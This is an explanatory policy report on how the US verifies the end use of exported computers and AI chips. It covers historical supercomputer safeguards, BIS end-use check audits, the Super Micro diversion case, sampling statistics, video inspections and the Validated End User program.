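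The task force first looked for a way to alter the hardware. Weapons calculations rely on floating-point arithmetic, a way of handling very large and very small numbers, which the live booking system did not need. IBM estimated that disabling it would cost about $50,000, but the Soviets could have restored it with a small wiring change and a disk that came with every machine of that series. Slowing it down instead would have meant reworking the software for about $3 million. The task force concluded that no feasible change to the processors would work. Altering AI chips would be harder still, because they have no comparable feature that military users need and civilian users do not.

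The task force turned instead to people and records. Its proposed conditions included the following:

- Western IBM staff would work at the site for at least three years and have free access to the computers at all times.
- Intourist would send the US embassy a monthly account of each processor's time, including idle time and maintenance, and an IBM representative would countersign it.
- IBM would supply 24 disk drives at first, instead of the 48 it had proposed, so that the system would have less spare capacity to divert.
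- IBM would keep no more than four months' worth of spare parts at the site after the first year, and the US government could order it to end all support if it suspected a significant diversion.

Monthly visits could replace the resident staff after three years if Intourist was using at least 75% of the system for its own functions. The US government would demand further explanation if it thought that more than 25% of a processor's running time was not adequately accounted for. The example firm uses 10% of its chips for its military project, which would break a promise of purely civilian use but stay within both limits.

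The task force predicted that its safeguards for a proposed sale would be reasonably effective against significant diversion to military work. It warned that safeguards "provide no guarantee" and only make diversion less likely, so the chance of a significant undetected diversion would grow with every additional installation.

It found no safeguard against use by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB already received a daily list of arriving tourists, and a good reservation system would give it better information on where they were staying and traveling. The system's ordinary output was what the KGB wanted, so nobody would have to run a secret program. Military use of a finished civilian AI model presents the same difficulty, because a monitor could account for every hour of computing and still miss that use.

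India's purchase of a Cray supercomputer for monsoon forecasting provides some evidence of safeguards in operation. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* that the US and India reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in 1986 after a year of deadlock. India settled for a less powerful model than it had requested. Martin and Raghuram (1996) report in *Fray over Cray* that the machine stayed under direct US security at a weather center in New Delhi until 1994.

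In 1992 the Times of India reported that the center had turned away scientists who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray cited the report as proof that the safeguards worked (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). The report is good evidence that the safeguards stopped people who openly asked for access, but stopping someone who disguised a missile calculation as weather research would have been harder.

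Disagreement over safeguards also cost Cray a sale. The company built a second computer, worth $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American agencies argued for two years over how to safeguard it. India withdrew in December 1992, and Cray could not find another buyer because the machine was by then outdated. India had meanwhile developed its own supercomputer, the Param. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought this vindicated the policy, since India had at least had to build the machine itself. But India could also use the Param in its nuclear program without American restrictions.

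In China, IBM engineer Zaphiris Christidis later did the kind of log review that Commerce had given up. He told The Next Platform, a technology publication, that the US government required an American citizen to check how China's weather service used a large IBM supercomputer. The logs recorded each job's running time and program name. Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the government. The work was slow because, he said, nobody simulating a nuclear explosion would reveal it in a file name.

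Christidis never saw anything suspicious, and he was confident that he would have known. It helped that he was an expert in weather software, that he worked at the site, and that the computer had only one approved purpose. A reviewer at the example firm would lack that last advantage because the firm has many legitimate training jobs of its own.

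## On-site inspections and their cheaper substitutes

BIS still checks exported goods mainly by sending someone to look at them, as Commerce did with supercomputers in the 1990s. The Commerce Department says these end-use checks can also cover goods that needed no license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them came before shipment. The rest came after delivery, when the United States can still punish a buyer but can no longer stop the export. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it visited the buyer before shipment for roughly one application in 560.

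### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, audited these checks twice in 2026. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, published that May, concerns goods that might reach Russia and Belarus, but it also describes the process BIS uses everywhere.

A check begins when a BIS specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. BIS issues guidelines each year on what to look for, but most of the eight specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about them or did not use them. One specialist looked at shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. The specialists searched millions of records largely by hand, and a senior BIS official said risky shipments were hard to find among them.

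Once a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS official stationed at a US embassy or consulate, then arranges the visit, so the company usually knows that someone is coming. Advance notice is a particular problem with AI chips, because an operator can switch a chip from one job to another in minutes. The example firm could pause its military project for a day and resume it after the officer left.

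The host government must also allow the visit. American applicants for licenses to export to China must generally ask the importer for an End-User Statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce if the listed items are worth more than $50,000. Many supercomputer exporters failed to obtain an earlier form of this certificate in 1998.

At the site, the officer tries to establish that the buyer can account for the goods and is using them as intended. The officer collects evidence and writes a trip report that recommends one of three ratings:

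- Favorable means that the buyer is using the item in full compliance with the license and US rules.
- Unfavorable means that there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion.
- Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or the officer could not find it.

A favorable rating implies more about AI chips than a visit can establish. The example firm would probably get a favorable rating even while breaking the ban, because the officer would complete the check and see nothing that justified an unfavorable one.

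Back at BIS, the specialist enters the result in a case-management system and a supervisor decides the final rating. After an unfavorable check, the specialist should open an investigative lead and put the company on an internal watch list, which brings extra scrutiny to future license applications. A company with an unverified check should also go on the watch list.

These steps often went wrong. The auditors examined 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal 2022 and 2023 and found that 111 had no supporting records in the system. For seven of those, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the trip report. Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had not produced an investigative lead. Of the companies in the 94 unverified checks, BIS never put 15 on the watch list and added another 19 only when the auditors asked about them.

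BIS defended the program by pointing out that almost 20% of its 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus had not been favorable. This is some evidence that visits uncover problems, but officers found signs of a violation in only 38 checks, or about 6%, and could not complete the rest of that 20%. The specialists had also chosen shipments that looked risky, so the figures are a poor guide to how common violations are in general.

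### Blocked checks and the Unverified List

When BIS cannot confirm a company's legitimacy through an end-use check, it can add the company to its public Unverified List, which warns exporters and subjects the company's transactions to more scrutiny. BIS has used the list sparingly. It added none of the companies from the 29 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022, and the following year it acted on 8 of 65. In one case, a company ignored BIS's request and had no office in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. An officer recommended listing the company, but a specialist did not nominate it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

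Until October 2022, a government could block inspections of its companies without doing them much harm. BIS then announced that if it could not complete a check within 60 days, it could move the company from the Unverified List to the much stricter Entity List, which rules out most unlicensed exports. A Chinese company can now lose its American suppliers if its government refuses an inspection.

China had not allowed a check in more than two years before the change. Kevin Kurland, a BIS enforcement official, testified that BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after it (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*). The timing suggests that the threat worked, although China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during that year, which would have made visits easier.

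The same policy did not open Russia to inspections, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The threat works only while a government still wants its companies to buy American goods. It secured visits in China, but 60 days gives a company plenty of time to prepare. A firm that had lent chips to a military institute could bring them back before the officer arrived.

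### The June 2026 audit of checks in China

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's second audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. It reports 642 verifications over five fiscal years, compared with about 9.35 million exports.

| Fiscal year | Verifications | Exports (millions) | Exports for each verification |
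|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 | 14,600 |

BIS selected about one export in 14,600 for a visit, but that ratio makes the program look weaker than it is because the total includes exports of every kind. In its reply to the May audit, BIS objected to this comparison, saying that most American exports are outside its authority and many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The share of AI chip shipments that BIS checked would be a fairer measure, but the audit gives no separate figure for chips.

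The number of verifications almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, the year the 60-day policy took effect. The figures for 2021 and 2022 seem to conflict with Kurland's statement that China was allowing no checks, but both can be right because the audit combines the mainland with Hong Kong and counts all verifications BIS approved, including some it never carried out.

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's system months or years later, including 23 that BIS had never conducted. Those 23 involved about $1.75 million of goods that raised concerns such as national security or possible military users. BIS had the descriptions of the goods blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were AI chips.

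The other 76 verifications were past BIS's deadlines for closing a case. A specialist is supposed to send a favorable result to a supervisor within 10 days and any other result within five. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two. In most cases an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated it. As a result, BIS did not open investigative leads for five verifications or put Chinese companies on its watch list after 13. Those companies could have applied for more American goods without the extra scrutiny that a bad result is meant to bring.

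Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system could not alert them to overdue checks, so they had to open each record to see its status. BIS told the auditors it had no plans to add automatic alerts because it intended to overhaul its computer systems.

The Inspector General recommended that supervisors regularly track each verification from approval to closure and report the results to the head of export enforcement. BIS accepted both recommendations but rejected the finding that it had not adequately enforced export controls for China. It said that end-use checks were only one part of enforcement and that the current administration was fixing weaknesses left by the previous one. The auditors replied that these checks are BIS's main way of verifying that buyers use exported goods as intended.

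As BIS points out, an audit of its visits does not cover all its enforcement, which also includes investigating companies, seizing shipments and imposing fines. But those measures depend on somebody first discovering a violation.

### BIS's staff and budget

Some of these failures come from poor management, but BIS also has few inspectors. During fiscal 2022 and 2023, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst, stationed in 10 locations worldwide. Two special agents based in the United States traveled to countries the officers did not cover. BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks in those two years. Export control officers carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. If their share was similar in the earlier period, each officer made about 120 checks a year, or one every two working days.

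The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that annual funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rose by $97 million between fiscal 2013 and 2024, roughly doubling in nominal terms and growing 52% after inflation. BIS gained 182 positions, but 104 of them went to a new office for the security of communications technology in the United States. The enforcement division grew 44%, from 171 positions to 247. Annual end-use checks rose 46%, from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023. Checks have grown roughly in line with enforcement staff, which suggests that BIS cannot make many more visits without more people.

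The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, more than twice its 2024 funding. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not close the gap between the bureau's resources and its work. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. BIS also rejected the Inspector General's recommendation in May that it work out how many checks of high-risk shipments would be enough. It argued that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush their visits. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks in its performance plan.

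### The Super Micro case

A visit is useful only if the inspector sees the real goods. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer."

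In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and that large numbers of them went on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

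To hide this, the defendants and their associates allegedly stocked warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones, first to deceive Super Micro's own compliance staff at an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker later relabeled some of the dummies and set them out for a Commerce Department officer to inspect. That inspection, in December 2025, was a post-shipment verification, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded.

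Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. The detailed account of the dummy servers comes from the indictment, and the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

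If the account is accurate, the group was trying to defeat the simplest check, whether the goods are where the buyer says they are. An inspector who compares serial-number stickers with a list verifies only the stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and compare the people present with a list of names submitted in advance. The last precaution responds to another allegation in the indictment, that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

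Testing is easier in a working data center than in a warehouse, where servers may still be in their boxes. BIS could treat long storage as a warning sign in itself, since a company that has paid for scarce AI chips normally wants to use them.

### What a sample of serial numbers can show

An inspector does not need to examine all 10,000 chips at the example firm to find out whether many have gone. Suppose that a fraction *f* of them is missing and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the list of chips delivered, then asks to see each one. The chance that a single pick is a chip still on the site is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *n* picks are still there is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

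P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the firm has sold 200 chips, *f* is 0.02. With 149 checks, the chance of failing to detect the loss is 0.98^149, or about 0.049, so the chance of detecting it is about 95%. Smaller losses take many more checks to detect.

| Chips missing from 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance of finding a gap with 149 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | Over 99.9% |
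| 200 | 149 | 95% |
| 100 | 299 | 78% |
| 8 | 3,744 | 11% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0% |

The formula allows the inspector to pick the same chip twice. An inspector who avoids repeats needs slightly fewer checks (148) to detect 200 missing chips and about 3,100 to detect eight. Sampling is still a poor way to detect the loss of a single eight-chip server, and one such server is enough for some military work.

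The inspector also has to pick chips at random from across the whole site. Chips usually disappear a whole server at a time, so reading all eight serial numbers in each of 19 servers, though quicker, would in effect be 19 checks rather than 152. If 2% of the servers were gone, this shortcut would lower the chance of noticing from 95% to about 32%.

Dummy chips also lower the chance of detection. If the firm replaced its 200 missing chips with copies that fooled the inspector half the time, 149 checks would have a 78% chance of exposing the fraud, the same as if only 100 chips were missing. If the copies always passed inspection, the chance would be zero.

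The inspector also needs a reliable list to sample from. BIS has license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record what companies shipped over time, not what is at a site today. Data centers that BIS has approved in advance must keep inventory logs for it, but most buyers are not required to. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending this requirement.

The last row of the table describes the example firm. It still has every chip it bought, so *f* is zero and the formula gives 1 − 1^*n*, which is zero for any *n*. The inspector could read all 10,000 serial numbers and find them in order while 1,000 of the chips were training the military institute's model. Better labels or more frequent visits would not help either, because the violation does not change anything the inspector counts.

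### Video inspections

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective for confirming where chips are, but too expensive for routine use, so they would reserve them for high-risk exports. They propose two kinds of video inspection as cheaper alternatives, both of which they rate as moderately effective. These ratings are judgments about how easily various adversaries could evade each method, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

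In the more permanent version, the data center installs fixed cameras. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate that identifies it, and its footage is stamped with the time and place. Each is also in view of at least one other camera, so that tampering would be recorded. The idea comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and United Nations inspectors used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

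Data centers cannot buy the IAEA's equipment because it is not on the market. Avellar and Grunewald identified a commercial camera that has the necessary certificates, but they could not confirm that it records time and location as required.

Alternatively, an employee can walk through the data center with a video camera while a remote auditor gives instructions, such as to turn into a particular aisle, open a certain server or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. This requires no permanent equipment, and auditors could use it to follow up on a suspicious result from another check.

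The main new danger is that a company could replace the live video with an AI-generated one showing a full and orderly data center. Unexpected instructions from the auditor make this harder, because the fake has to respond at once and stay consistent with what the auditor has already seen. Laser scanners could also register any movement around the guarded equipment, so a cheating company would have to fool the scanners as well as fake the video. As video generation improves, auditors will probably have to rely more on such independent measurements and less on video.

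Video also doesn't help detect physical dummies unless the auditor asks for proof that the equipment works. The auditor sees the same sticker a visitor would, but cannot touch the server. Staff could display a dashboard listing the chips, but the company controls the computer that produces it.

Inspections can also miss secret projects. In the 1980s, the IAEA's inspections in Iraq concentrated on particular facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to combine inspections with other information about a country's nuclear activities. Cameras at a chip buyer's data center could also miss a secret project, even one running on the chips they film.

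### Short-notice chip returns

BIS could inspect some of a firm's chips without visiting the site. It would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would compare the chips with export records and send them back. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive, BIS would investigate or inspect the site. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, although nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls.

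One argument is that the burden on owners would be small because data centers already replace faulty chips. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, operators physically replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips per year. BIS could also lend owners substitutes from a reserve stock.

The argument works for a few requests but not for a thorough check of one site. At that replacement rate, a firm with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 2% loss, BIS would need the firm to return 149 chips, more than three times as many. BIS could spread the requests over several years, but it would then take longer to notice missing chips.

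BIS would first need a central registry of chips and their owners, which does not exist. It would depend on foreign companies and governments to keep the registry accurate after resales. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a chip with a false serial number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

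The short deadline is meant to show that a chip was already in the right country. That would help against smuggling from Malaysia to China, but much less with a buyer inside China. If the example firm had moved 1,000 chips to the military institute across town, it could retrieve any that BIS requested and deliver them to a consulate within two days. Examining a chip would not show what it had recently been used for either, because its main memory loses its contents when the power is off.

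### Accredited private auditors

Private companies could do much of this work if BIS lacks the staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, who would inspect data centers, direct video tours and review sellers' records. The auditors would upload their reports and photographs to a BIS database, and BIS's own officers could concentrate on suspicious cases. No accreditation system exists yet, so BIS would have to set standards and supervise the auditors before using them saved any effort.

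Auditors could have more technical knowledge than an embassy officer who checks both machine tools and AI servers. They could also visit more often, since their numbers would not depend on BIS's budget. But if the chip buyer or seller chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason not to find problems. BIS could counter this by assigning auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections and withdrawing accreditation from those who missed obvious violations.

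Private auditors would face the same tricks as government inspectors. In the Super Micro case, the alleged dummies were ready for the manufacturer's audit months before the Commerce Department's visit. Auditors would also have no automatic right to enter a data center in China. The seller would have to write access into the contract, or BIS would have to make it a condition of the license. Even then, the Chinese government could object.

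More inspections would also give BIS more results to act on. Its specialists left 76 verifications open past their deadlines when BIS was approving an average of fewer than 130 a year for China and Hong Kong. If private auditors carried out many more inspections and BIS did not improve its follow-up, more companies with bad results could keep buying American chips before BIS reviewed those results.

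## The Validated End User program

BIS can also save inspectors' time by vetting a buyer once instead of reviewing each of its orders. Its Validated End User (VEU) program, which began in June 2007, lets an approved foreign company receive listed controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In return, the company submits to a review of its business, keeps records and agrees to admit American officials.

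For most of its history, the program has dealt with the machines and materials that factories in China use to make chips. These raise much the same problem as AI chips. An etching machine can help make chips for a phone company one week and a radar maker the next without being moved, so its location is weak evidence of its end use.

### What the buyer and the government exchange

The program was for "trusted" companies with a long licensing history and a record of civilian use, as GAO reported in 2008. An applicant lists the goods it wants and the sites that will receive them. The Commerce Department then checks four things:

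- whether the company meets the regulations, including who owns it and how it plans to comply
- whether its application matches its licensing and enforcement history
- whether the goods suit its stated business
- what the intelligence agencies know about it

A committee from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments votes on which companies to approve. Approval must be unanimous, so any one department can block it, but a majority can revoke an approval.

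GAO compared the arrangement with ordinary licensing as it stood in 2008:

| | Individual license | VEU authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The exporter | The buyer |
| Duration | Usually two years | Indefinite, unless the committee revokes it |
| Review before shipment | Every application | Once, when the company applies |
| Visits after delivery | Post-shipment verification, often a condition of the license | On-site review, if the committee wants one |
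| End-User Statement from the Chinese government | Necessary for controlled goods worth more than $50,000 | Not necessary |

Commerce expected the program to reduce exporters' paperwork and give its own staff more time for unfamiliar buyers. The first five approved companies had accounted for 18% of the value of licensed trade with China in 2006, and Commerce thought five more would raise the share to 40%. However, the head of its technology evaluation office told GAO that license applications were increasing every year, so the time saved might only be enough to maintain the existing level of oversight.

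The government gave up some checks under the Validated End User (VEU) program. Between fiscal 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses for chip-making equipment and materials going to China, and 903 of them (62%) required a post-shipment verification. VEU shipments had no such requirement. It is hard to tell how much oversight was lost, because officials may not have made every visit the licenses required. Commerce would not let GAO publish the number of visits, arguing that it could show violators where officials were looking.

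Paper reviews were supposed to fill the gap. Every six months, Commerce would examine each approved company using its own reports, public information and intelligence. Once the company had started receiving goods, a second six-monthly review would also draw on American export records. The committee could order a visit if something looked wrong.

### Where a mixed-use firm fits

One of the committee's criteria is that the applicant engages only in civilian activities. Applied strictly, this criterion excludes the example firm, which uses a tenth of its chips for a military institute. It would exclude the firm even if the firm promised to do all its military work on Chinese chips.

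That strictness simplifies one part of verification, because if a company has no military customers, nobody has to work out which of its machines served them. But the government then has to establish that the company has none, and the criterion gives firms a reason to hide military contracts, since declaring one ends their chance of approval.

An approved company must also certify that it will use the goods only at the approved sites and only for civilian purposes. The example firm would use the goods only at those sites, but it would violate the certification by also using them for military work.

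The main safeguard for the second promise is the company's own records. GAO's example is an order-tracking system that would let visiting officials verify a list of customers. Commerce let each applicant decide how to show civilian use, but it could add requirements by letter, such as screening customers or making only certain kinds of chips. It treated these letters as confidential.

An order book is fairly good evidence at a chip factory because an auditor can compare it with the chips the factory ships. The auditor would have less to compare at the example firm, where the finished product would be a file rather than a physical shipment, and the accounts might list the military project as a software contract with a civilian-sounding company.

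Another difficulty is that an approval has no expiry date. A company that took on its first military customer five years after approval would never have to file a renewal application and answer the question about military customers again. Reviewers would have to catch the change in the six-monthly reviews, which depend heavily on what the company reports.

### Military links among the first participants

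Commerce announced the first five companies in October 2007. Applied Materials China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC Electronics (HHNEC) could receive chip-making equipment or materials. The other two were National Semiconductor and BHA Aerocomposite Parts, a maker of aircraft components.

Three months later, *In China We Trust?* (Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, 2008) argued that two of the five companies did not meet the criteria. HHNEC belonged, through a chain of companies, to China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group that made military electronics and consumer goods. The US Justice Department had described another of the group's subsidiaries as a "technology procurement arm" of the Chinese military. The State Department had penalized a third subsidiary in December 2006 under a law against weapons proliferation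 to Iran and Syria.

BHA's owners were AVIC I, a state company that built fighters and bombers, and two American companies, Boeing and Hexcel. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control pointed out that both American companies, which might have been expected to notice any misuse, had recently paid fines over alleged export violations involving China.

It also described how a participant could cheat by ordering more than it needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. Exporters reported their VEU shipments only once a year, so officials might not see the size of the orders until long after the goods were in use. If officials discovered the diversion, the penalty might be no worse than losing VEU status.

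These findings concern ownership and do not show that HHNEC or BHA diverted anything. The dispute is largely about whether "exclusively civilian" should describe the company or the whole group it belongs to. HHNEC might meet that standard on its own, but its parent plainly did not. The distinction matters for AI chips too, because a large technology group could apply through a subsidiary that runs only a shopping site.

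The findings led a member of Congress to ask how the two companies had been approved, according to Export Law Blog's *Two of Five BIS Validated End Users Linked to Chinese Military* (2008). Commerce officials told GAO that the committee had not visited any of the five companies before approving them because its members already knew the companies from their many past licenses. A clean licensing history is some evidence that a company is reliable, but it shows only that earlier checks had found no violation, and China had allowed few checks.

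### The 2008 audit

GAO published its audit in September 2008 and recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China. Commerce had called on-site reviews critical to its long-term support for the program, but had started it without an agreement with China that specifically covered the reviews.

In October 2007, the month the first five companies won approval, China's commerce ministry forbade Chinese organizations to host foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The ministry could now block visits that the companies had promised to accept. It also asked the U.S. Commerce Department to stop approving companies until the two governments had settled the terms.

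*GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program* (Mark, 2008) reported that Commerce rejected the audit's "fundamental premise." Commerce argued that it could make the visits under a classified arrangement the two countries had reached in 2004.

GAO accepted that relying on the 2004 arrangement might work as a stopgap, but noted that the arrangement depended on End-User Statements from the Chinese government, which the VEU rules did not require. In April 2008 Commerce had asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. If a company declined, Commerce might have no right to visit. A company that agreed took on paperwork that the program was supposed to remove, and one participant said that some of its suppliers were still using ordinary licenses to avoid that paperwork. Commerce had so far requested one review, which the two governments agreed to postpone while they negotiated.

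Commerce also had no agreed procedure for choosing which companies to visit. It circulated draft procedures in April 2008, ten months after creating the program, and the other departments had still not agreed to them in September. Possible criteria included the volume of goods, their military usefulness, the company's ownership and intelligence reports. Commerce had no specific procedures for conducting the visits either, and its export control officer in Beijing told the auditors that it was unclear how a visit would work.

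Commerce replied that it already had general procedures for end-use checks and would tailor its guidance for each review to the company. GAO agreed that reviews needed tailoring but said common procedures were necessary to keep them consistent. It also noted that Commerce had repeatedly described VEU reviews and end-use checks as distinct activities with different purposes. GAO considered VEU reviews more comprehensive and therefore found procedures written for end-use checks insufficient.

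Commerce was right that it had some basis for visits, but the auditors had the stronger argument because Commerce had not yet made a visit. Little equipment had been shipped under the program at that point. By June 2008, only one of the three chip companies had received any, and the program accounted for about 6% of chip-making equipment exports to China. The audit describes no misuse, but with so few shipments and no visits, there was little chance of finding any.

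The Washington Times (2008) reported in December that Commerce had drafted a rule to suspend the program. A month later, Commerce reached an agreement with China on visits and announced that the program was fully in effect. Commerce officials told GAO that reviews had begun. The agreement with China is also classified, so the public cannot tell how much notice a company gets or whether inspectors may examine its orders and customers.

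### Chip factories and the removals of 2024 and 2025

The program later became important to foreign companies with chip factories in China. BIS tightened its controls on chip-making equipment in October 2022, and in 2023 it expanded the VEU program so that a few of these companies could bring in most American goods, software and technology without licenses.

In December 2024, BIS removed some participants from the VEU program in the same rule that added a large number of entities to the Entity List. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published at the same time, states that the Entity List changes were meant to tighten control of critical technologies and reduce "the risk of diversion to entities of concern." That aim reflects concern about possible diversion and is not an accusation that a VEU participant had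 already misused anything.

The next removals had an openly commercial reason. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published in September, ended the authorizations of three factories from December 31. Two were the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. The third was a plant in Dalian that was still listed under Intel's name although SK hynix had bought it.

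BIS said it was closing a "Biden-era loophole," a phrase that fits only the 2023 expansion, since the program dates from the Bush administration. The agency objected that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege, and said that requiring licenses would put the foreign companies "on par with their competitors." It gave the companies 120 days to obtain licenses.

These explanations do not suggest that an inspector had caught any of the factories working for the Chinese military. The vetting may have selected reliable companies, or the reviews may have been unable to detect misuse. BIS does not publish the results of the reviews, so there is no good way to tell which.

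The 2025 decision may also have weakened the program's main incentive for companies to keep honest records and admit inspectors, which is that good behavior protects their status. By BIS's account, Samsung and SK hynix lost that status for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

### The 2024 version for data centers

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule that took effect on October 2, 2024, extended the program to AI chips. A data center with Data Center VEU status could receive advanced chips and the computers containing them without a license for each shipment. The approval covered only the items and the address named in it, and data centers in China and other Country Group D:5 countries could not apply, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explained.

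The example firm is therefore ineligible because of its location, regardless of how it uses its chips. A Chinese company could not avoid the chip controls by building elsewhere, either. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for sites in other countries.

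The new version asked for much more than the old one. Its requirements fall into four groups.

Before a data center could be approved, its own government had to approach the Commerce and State departments and give assurances, according to *Data Center Validated End User Program*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL. This requirement looks like a lesson from 2007, when Commerce approved companies first and negotiated with their government afterwards.

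Applicants needed a cybersecurity plan in line with standards from NIST, the US technical standards agency. The plan had to cover matters including who can log in and how staff report incidents. Capacity, a trade publication, also lists round-the-clock monitoring and strict access controls. These measures protect chips and data from thieves and hackers, but they do little to stop an owner from giving a military customer access.

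Twice a year, the data center had to send BIS an inventory of the chips it had received, with the dates, and a description of how it was using its computing power (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). It also had to provide information about its customers. Exporters that shipped to it from other countries also had to report twice a year, so BIS could compare the two sets of figures.

The operator had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, partly to guard against "both the misuse and diversion of computing resources," according to WTTL. The example firm misuses its chips but does not divert them.

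The inventory would give inspectors the current list that they need for sampling serial numbers.

The reports on use and customers come closer to verifying end use than any other part of the program, but the operator writes them. If the example firm were in an eligible country, it could describe the 1,000 chips as training a model for a corporate client and name its civilian contractor. Both statements might be true and still hide the project. Training runs often last weeks, so the firm could also start and finish one between two reports, and a description of its computing on the reporting date would leave it out.

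An official on site could ask to see the contract behind a large job, compare it with the job's running time and question the engineers. That would be a far better check than counting chips. But the official would need to understand AI workloads and have access to commercially sensitive records, and the check would be unreliable if the firm had falsified those records.

The criteria that WTTL lists for data centers include the applicant's compliance record, its ability to meet the program's requirements, its relationships with other companies, and its plans for acquiring and controlling technology. The list omits exclusively civilian activity, which was among the criteria in 2007, so under it a data center with some military customers in a friendly country would not be automatically ineligible. This is more realistic for a cloud provider, which may have thousands of customers, but it again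 makes it necessary to distinguish one customer's work from another's.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world and controlled the unreleased weights of some advanced models. VEU status would have become far more valuable because so many more shipments would have needed a license.

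The rule divided Data Center VEU status into two versions. Universal status would have allowed a company headquartered in the United States or a close ally to build data centers in many countries under one approval. National status was open to companies from a wider range of countries but covered one country at a time. Data centers in D:5 countries remained ineligible for both.

A company with universal status would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could have put no more than 7% in any other single country. These limits concern only the location and number of chips, which BIS could check from inventories and visits.

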